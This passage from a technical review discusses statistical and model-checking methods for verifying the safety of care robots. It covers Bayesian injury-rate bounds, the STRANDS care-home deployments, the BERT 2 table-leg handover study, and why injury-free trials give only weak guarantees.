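If the wearer's arm has stiffened, the second estimate is the useful one. But fast forgetting also makes the robot overreact to chance. Once $k$ is much larger than $c_0$, the starting estimate has almost no influence, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ the result depends mainly on a few recent recoveries. Even if the true rate stayed at 0.8, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.18, so the robot would often conclude that it was failing. With $\alpha = 1.02$ the standard deviation falls to 0.04, but the estimate then contains about as much information as the last hundred recoveries, which take eight months of dressing to collect. Replacing $k$ in the two fractions with the sum of the weights would preserve some of the starting estimate's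 influence and make the result steadier, but the robot would react more slowly.

If the robot updates all the outcomes of a state from the same events with the same weights, and the starting estimates add up to 1, the formula's new estimates also add up to 1. This is an advantage for the ten-state model, whose published formula can give a negative probability of failure.

However, the formula returns a single estimate, so the robot can calculate the same risk from ten recoveries as from a thousand.

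### Harms that have not happened yet

Counting past events is least helpful for an injury that nobody has yet observed. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) treats such one-off events separately from regular ones. It uses rates, such as injuries per hour, and continuous-time models.

For a one-off event, the engineer only has to state how confident they are that the rate lies within certain limits. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the highest and lowest average rate that any of them gives after $t$ hours without the event. In the simplest case, the engineer is confident to degree $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The paper's simplified upper bound is then

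$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon t - 1}}{t} \quad \text{for } t < \frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{\theta} \quad \text{afterwards}$$

Suppose an engineer is 80 per cent confident that a care robot causes at most one serious injury in 10,000 hours. The table compares the bound with the rule of three, which uses no prior.

| Hours without an injury | Upper bound with the prior | Rule of three |
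|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 970 hours | 1 in 33 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 hours | 1 in 330 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 hours | 1 in 3,300 hours |
| 100,000 | 1 in 8,000 hours | 1 in 33,000 hours |

The columns measure slightly different things, since the first limits an average and the second is a 95 per cent confidence limit. In the first two rows, the low bound clearly comes mostly from the prior, which after 1,000 hours makes it about 15 times lower than the data alone would. In the last row, the prior keeps the bound higher than the data alone would. More injury-free hours never bring it below 1 in 8,000, and even the exact version can't go below 1 in 10,000, because the engineer's statement is compatible with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues observe the same levelling off in their experiments. The engineer can add lower limits to the prior, but then has to justify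 confidence in those too.

For regular events, such as snags, they use the formula

$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

where $n$ is the number of events in $t$ hours, $\lambda_0$ is the prior rate and $t_0$ says how many hours of observation the prior is worth. Because experts may disagree, both $\lambda_0$ and $t_0$ can be ranges. Suppose that their prior rates run from 0.1 to 0.3 snags an hour and are worth 10 to 50 hours. After 20 snags in 100 hours, the method gives a range of 0.167 to 0.233.

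That range reflects disagreement between the experts but not random variation in the number of events observed. The ordinary 95 per cent interval for 20 events in 100 hours is 0.122 to 0.309 per hour, more than twice as wide. If the experts agreed on one prior, the range would shrink to a single number even after one hour of observation. An engineer who needs a guarantee should therefore not read these ranges as confidence intervals.

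Their case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains of floating wind turbines and cleans the dirty ones. The robot must keep the chance of catastrophic damage below 5 per cent and save enough energy for the rest of the mission. It updates its estimates before each cleaning attempt and checks up to 64 plans. In one run, all eight remaining plans were acceptable before the first attempt at the third chain. Seven were acceptable after one failure and five after two, and the third attempt succeeded. Nearly all the computing time went to model checking rather than to the estimates.

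Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more unknown parameters require more computation, that building the model takes expertise, and that even a partial prior can be hard to obtain. In care, the prior may be the hardest part, because few people have enough experience of injuries from dressing robots to judge how likely they are.

### Estimates that pass from model to model

Uncertainty can also disappear when a number from one model is used in another. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* describes a tool, ULTIMATE, that solves the four linked parts of the dressing system together. Two of the parts depend on each other because the user monitor's accuracy affects how often the system uses each classifier, and that frequency affects the monitor's accuracy. ULTIMATE turns this loop into equations and solves them numerically. The full calculation of the lowest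 possible failure probability took 3.1 seconds on a laptop.

The tool estimates the outside parameters, such as the speed of garment picking, from a simple average or a Bayesian update, each of which returns a single value. The paper's example of picking data begins with durations of 47, 92 and 61 seconds. If every pick succeeds, these three durations give an estimated probability of 0.74 of finishing within the 90-second limit, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 0.96. With 30 durations and the same average, the interval would still run from 0.60 to 0.85. The dressing model receives only the single value, so its result does not reflect this difference in uncertainty.

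The picking model also assumes that the arm is as likely to finish in the next second at the start as it is after a minute. With an average of 67 seconds, this gives the arm a 14 per cent chance of finishing within ten seconds, even if it can't reach the peg that fast. Measuring more durations won't correct this error, because it comes from the model's assumption.

### Errors outside the interval

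An interval estimate accounts for the error from having too few observations, but not for errors from studying the wrong people or conditions, or from using a model with the wrong structure. The table uses the dressing chain to show all three errors with the same data. In each row, the team observes that 80 per cent of recoveries succeed and calculates the completion probability from the five-state chain, taking the other two probabilities as known.

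| What the real situation is | True completion | Interval from 200 recoveries | Interval from 2,000 recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain is right and $r = 0.8$ | 0.935 | 0.923 to 0.944 | 0.931 to 0.938 |
| The robot's user cannot move their arm, so $r = 0.3$ | 0.846 | 0.923 to 0.944 | 0.931 to 0.938 |
| Attempts after a snag succeed with probability 0.6, not 0.8 | 0.921 | 0.923 to 0.944 | 0.931 to 0.938 |

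In the second and third rows, the true value is outside both intervals, and the extra data only make the wrong answer look more precise.

The second row could describe a team that tests on healthy colleagues. Their log would not reveal the mistake, because it contains nobody like the user. A milder version of this problem occurs when many observations come from few people, as in the dressing controller's trials, which had two participants. If recoveries with the same person have a correlation of 0.2, then 200 recoveries from two people provide about as much information about wearers in general as ten recoveries from ten people. The interval for $r$ becomes so wide that the requirement is undecided again.

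The method of Schnitzer and colleagues can sometimes reveal a wrong model structure, because there may be no set of parameters that satisfies all the measured intervals at once. If the model is right, the chance of this is at most the chosen error rate, 0.1 per cent in their experiments, so it is strong evidence that the model is wrong. This check isn't possible when the intervals are learned separately.

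However, their method would miss the error in the third row. It first pools all observations that the model describes with the same formula, and the five-state chain has a single "dressing" state for first and later attempts, so the pooled count contains no contradiction.

Comparing the chain's prediction with the share of dressings that end in completion would take about 1,600 dressings, or more than two years, to reveal the small difference between 0.935 and 0.921. Recording whether each attempt followed a snag is much quicker. The chain predicts that 128 of the log's 160 attempts after a successful recovery will succeed, while in the third row only about 96 would. With those records, an engineer would notice a gap of that size after a few dozen such attempts.

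## Physical trials and deployments

A robot that works for weeks can collect its own records and use them to correct its model. The STRANDS project tried this with mobile robots in a large care home for older people in Vienna and an office in Tewkesbury, England. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes two deployments at each site. In the care home, the robot guided visitors, helped with walking therapy, and showed staff and residents news and the daily menu on a touch screen. Some of the residents may have had severe dementia. In the office, the robot did security work, such as looking for open fire exits.

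| | Care home 2014 | Care home 2015 | Office 2014 | Office 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in service | 20.8 days | 27.3 days | 21.0 days | 35.1 days |
| Distance | 27.9 km | 23.4 km | 20.6 km | 44.3 km |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 865 | 963 | 4,631 |
| Separate runs | 18 | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| Longest run | 7.1 days | 15.3 days | 6.8 days | 28.0 days |
| Share of permitted hours spent on tasks | 39% | 54% | 18% | 51% |

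The care home accounts for 48 of the project's 104 days and 51 of its 116 kilometres. A run ended when the robot failed beyond recovery or needed expert help it had not requested. Most failures in 2014 came from the team's own software, which they then made more robust. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in that software, four because of faults in other software or hardware, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The robot's route model included none of these events.

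The robots got stuck far more often. Across the two 2015 deployments, they recovered from navigation failures 900 times, or about once every 75 metres. In 177 of those cases, something had pressed the robot's bumper, which stops it from driving, so it had to ask someone nearby to push it clear. That is nearly three rescues per day of service, not counting requests for help after other failures. Hawes and colleagues don't report what pressed the bumper, so these figures don't show how often, if ever, a robot touched a person.

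The robots used an MDP to choose their routes. Each time a robot travelled between two connected places on its map, it logged how long the trip took and whether it succeeded. A program looked for regular patterns in the logs and predicted each connection's chance of success at the current time of day. Solving an MDP with these predictions gave a route that favoured quick and reliable connections. A separate scheduler decided when to do each task. In the care home, the scheduler also learned where and when people used the touch screen. The number of people who used the screen per day rose during the 2015 deployment, but there was no control group, so the rise may have happened because people became used to the robot.

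These deployments show that a robot can rely on an MDP for weeks in its ordinary work. They don't show how much the MDP helped, because Hawes and colleagues did not compare the predicted success rates with the actual ones, or the chosen routes with the shortest ones. A robot that stops using a corridor because it is unreliable also gets no new data about it, so it might keep avoiding the corridor long after someone has removed the obstacle.

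### Finish the task, or do as much as possible

Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, describe a planner that they used on the STRANDS robots. It has three priorities, in strict order:

1. Maximise the probability of finishing the whole task.
2. If the robot can't finish, make as much progress as possible.
3. Minimise the expected time.

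To measure progress, the planner turns the task into an automaton that records which parts the robot has completed. Each state of the automaton has a distance from completion, and the robot makes progress when that distance falls. The planner combines the automaton with the MDP of the building and runs value iteration on all three goals at once. It compares actions by the second goal only if they tie on the first, and by the third only if they tie on both.

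In a simulated office, the robot had to visit three rooms without entering a forbidden spot. Each door was open with probability 0.9, so the highest possible probability of success was $0.9^3 = 0.729$. One connection on the direct route had a 0.2 chance of taking the robot to the forbidden spot. The planner therefore chose a detour, which achieved this maximum with an expected time of about 17 seconds. If the robot finds a door closed, it can no longer finish the task, so a planner that only maximises the chance of finishing rates all further actions equally. This planner instead sends the robot to the nearest room it has not yet visited.

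The order of the priorities matters because, if saving time came first, the best policy could be to make the task impossible as soon as possible and then stop. But putting the chance of finishing strictly first can also produce odd behaviour, such as taking an hour's detour to raise that chance by one in a million.

Lacerda and colleagues tested scalability on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, using models with up to ten rooms. Each extra room adds a door that may be open, closed or unchecked, so ten doors have up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. The planner solved all of these models. PRISM, when maximising just the chance of finishing the task, was noticeably faster only on the largest model. A competing method, which lets the engineer set a penalty for each part of the task that the robot skips, ran out of memory at eight rooms.

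The largest real site was an office in Milton Keynes, with over 2,000 square metres of floor and 94 places on the map. The robot collected an object from one person and took it to another, or brought it back if the recipient didn't take it. At four doors it had to wait for someone to hold the door open. The MDP had 10,976 states, or 16,672 when combined with the task's automaton. Building the model, solving it in PRISM and converting the policy into a form the robot could execute took less than 7 seconds in total. Lacerda and colleagues list the Vienna care home among the places where they used the planner, but give no map size or solving time for it. They also don't report how many deliveries in Milton Keynes succeeded.

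The model is small mainly because it contains no moving people. It represents a crowded corridor only as a lower chance of getting through and a longer expected travel time. Tracking one person's position among the same 94 places would increase the number of states from 10,976 to about a million. The model also uses the probabilities for a single time of day throughout the task, which keeps it small but could make it inaccurate if a long task runs into the lunch break.

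Seven seconds is fast enough to plan a delivery, and because the policy covers every outcome in the model, the robot does not have to replan when it finds a door closed. It is too slow for avoiding someone who steps in front of the robot, since a person walking at one metre per second covers seven metres in that time. The STRANDS robots used a conventional obstacle-avoidance program for this, so the MDP's guarantees do not cover collisions with people.

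Care robots often have deadlines too. *Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017) extends PRISM to produce controllers with a guaranteed probability of finishing a task within a time limit. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission planning for mobile robots with probabilistic guarantees*, the group later planned to work on underwater and nuclear sites and teams of robots rather than on closer contact with people.

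### A handover tested in three ways

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied physical interaction more directly. Their robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and passes a table leg to someone assembling a table. It picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pull. At least 95 per cent of handovers had to succeed for factory use, and at least 60 per cent for use in a research laboratory.

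The team first built a PRISM model that assumed an attentive person and sensors that were each right 95 per cent of the time. It gave a success rate of almost exactly 100 per cent. In the simulator, however, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the PRISM model did not allow for. The team then tested the real gripper, which dropped the leg in 3 of 100 attempts.

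Finally, ten volunteers each did ten handovers, after practising until they had succeeded three times in a row. Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice and failed to sense the person's pull seven times. Three times its tracking system briefly lost the leg, so the robot wrongly registered that the person's hand was not on the leg. The simulator's 80 per cent was closer to the observed 88 per cent than PRISM's 100 per cent was, but partly by luck, because the simulated robot dropped the leg far too often and the simulator did not reproduce the sensor failures at all.

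After the team adjusted the simulator to match the observed failures, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8 per cent) succeeded. The team also made four corrections to the PRISM model.

| Version of the PRISM model | Predicted success | States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 42,960 |
| Measured sensor error rates | 100.0% | 31,120 |
| Only one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% | 15,614 |
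| Robot may drop the leg | 88.2% | 15,615 |
| Software may crash | 88.0% | 15,623 |

Adding the measured error rates changed almost nothing, because the model let the sensors keep trying for up to 100 seconds and treated every reading as independent. If one reading missed a pull, a later one would almost always detect it. But the error rates were measured per handover, not per reading. Applying them to each reading independently is the same kind of mistake as assuming that a camera's misses in three successive frames are independent.

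Allowing one reading per handover fixed the prediction and halved the number of states, but engineers can no longer use the model to find out whether giving the sensors more time would help.

More computing power would not have revealed the mistake. PRISM took 37 to 90 seconds to build each version of the model and about a fifth of a second or less to compute the success rate. Simulation was slower, at 69 seconds per handover, so 500 handovers would take almost ten hours if run one after another. But simulation exposed a crash in the robot's control software that the volunteers never encountered, so the last row of the table includes a crash.

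The final agreement between 88.0, 87.8 and 88 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The PRISM result is simply the product of four rates:

$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880$$

The first three come from the same 100 handovers that the model is supposed to predict. The agreement shows that the model now includes the failures that occurred, but the only PRISM prediction made before the experiment, 100 per cent, was wrong. Webster and colleagues summarise the three results as 87.9 per cent, plus or minus 0.1, where the margin describes how close the three numbers are to each other. If the handovers were independent, 88 successes in 100 would give a 95 per cent interval from 80 to 93 per cent, which is still enough to reject the factory requirement and accept the laboratory one.

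The published results allow a rough test of how well a success rate estimated from one group predicts the rate for new people. The first five volunteers succeeded in 43 of 50 handovers and the other five in 45 of 50, so the prediction would have been quite close. Individual volunteers succeeded in 6 to 10 of their 10 handovers.

Applying the same rate to people who need care would be risky. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and none had a disability that would affect the task. Webster and colleagues attribute all seven missed pulls to volunteers pulling more gently than usual. Someone with weak hands might pull that gently every time. If the robot missed half of that person's pulls and nothing else changed, the success rate would fall to 47 per cent.

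### Model checking on board, and recent trials

The STRANDS robots solved an MDP before setting off. A robot that must replan while moving has much less time, and starting a separate model checker can use up most of it. In an earlier experiment with a simulated car, the model checker SPIN checked the model in about 20 milliseconds, but compiling it and exchanging messages raised the delay to about 3 seconds.

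In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) avoid this delay by building a small model checker into the robot's code. The robot makes a temporary model of the obstacles around it, which keeps the number of states low. The checker then tests the claim that no suitable sequence of actions exists. If the claim is false, the counterexample is a sequence that works, and the robot follows it. This method got a real, low-powered robot out of dead ends better than a controller that looks only one step ahead.

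But it is still far from checking the safety of a care robot. The model contains no probabilities, the plan does not aim for a destination, and the obstacles have to stay still, whereas people move. The formulas that Rafiq and colleagues prepare in advance may be more practical for requirements with probabilities.

Probabilistic model checkers can also supply policies for robots to look up as they work. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025) uses Storm to compute a policy and stores it as a table of states and actions, which common robot software can execute. The test task is to arrange blocks. The program that generates the MDP can reduce modelling work, but it relies on assumptions. For example, if an effect has probability 0.9 and could lead to either of two states, the program can assign 0.45 to each. For a robot that handles people,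 someone would have to check whether that even split was accurate.

Other recent trials resemble care more closely but measure different things. *Beyond Detection* (2025) describes a test of two robots in a mock hospital ward with 16 students (average age 22). The researchers tested how well the system predicted that someone was about to get out of bed. Each student did this test 15 times and tried to trick the system on five of those attempts. The students then interacted with a mobile robot without instructions and filled in a questionnaire about the experience.

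In *GRACE* (2025), a robot handed objects to people at positions suited to each person's range of movement. Participants rated their agency, physical effort and safety as better than with less personalized methods, and task success did not fall. These results are useful for designing a care robot, but the safety ratings do not measure the probability of harm.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a 2024 workshop, describes 11 case studies, including Care-O-bot and the table-leg handover. In another, engineers tested a robot arm for grasping space debris and found that requirements which seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. Robot-assisted dressing could have the same problem, since cloth and skin are hard to simulate.

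### What a trial without injuries shows

The handover study had three requirements about physical safety. PRISM could not check any of them because the model contained no distances or speeds, so the team relied on simulation and on the experiments with volunteers.

| Requirement | Experiments: passed | Simulations: passed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not close its hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 |
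| The robot starts at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 |
| The hand moves slower than 250 mm per second within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | not tested |

The experiments readily revealed that the robot sometimes moved too fast when it reset itself, a common fault for which Webster and colleagues recommend a speed limit. Their text gives 78 violations, but their table lists 78 passes and 20 failures. Simulation did not test the last requirement because the simulated hand never came within 10 centimetres of the person.

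Passing 90 out of 90 sounds reassuring, but the rule of three applies to physical trials as well as to simulated runs. It follows from a short calculation. If each trial has a probability $p$ of harm and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

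If a robot never moves too fast near the person in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its probability of doing so in any one trial is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact bound is 3.3 per cent for 90 trials and 11 per cent for 25. At 3.3 per cent, a robot that hands over ten objects a day would move too fast near the person about once every three days.

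Even these bounds are optimistic, because the 90 results came from at most ten people and so weren't independent. In the extreme case where each person's trials all turn out the same way, there are effectively only ten trials, and the bound rises to 26 per cent.

Longer deployments have the same limitation. Hawes and colleagues don't report injuries, but even if nobody was hurt during the 48 days in the care home, the upper bound would still be one injury every 16 days. To bring the bound for a dressing robot down to one injury in 10,000 dressings, a team would need 30,000 dressings without an injury. That would take 41 years with one robot that dresses someone twice a day, or five months with a hundred such robots. A significant change to the software or the group of users could mean starting the count again.

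None of these trials or deployments tested a calculated safety probability for close contact with someone receiving care. The STRANDS robots worked among care-home residents, but their MDPs predicted whether a robot would get through a corridor. The handover study involved contact with healthy volunteers, and its PRISM model left out distance and speed. The dressing controller's trials also used healthy participants, and the ten-state dressing model uses illustrative probabilities instead of measured ones.

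A trial could test such a prediction if it concerned something more frequent than injury, such as the sleeve pulling harder than a set limit. Suppose a model predicted this in 2 per cent of dressings, and the team published the figure before the trial. Ten users with two dressings a day would complete 500 dressings in 25 days. If the pull exceeded the limit in 10 of them, the 95 per cent interval would run from 1.1 to 3.6 per cent, or somewhat wider if a few people supplied most of the data. This result would support the prediction about force, but the team would still need separate evidence on how often that much force injures someone.
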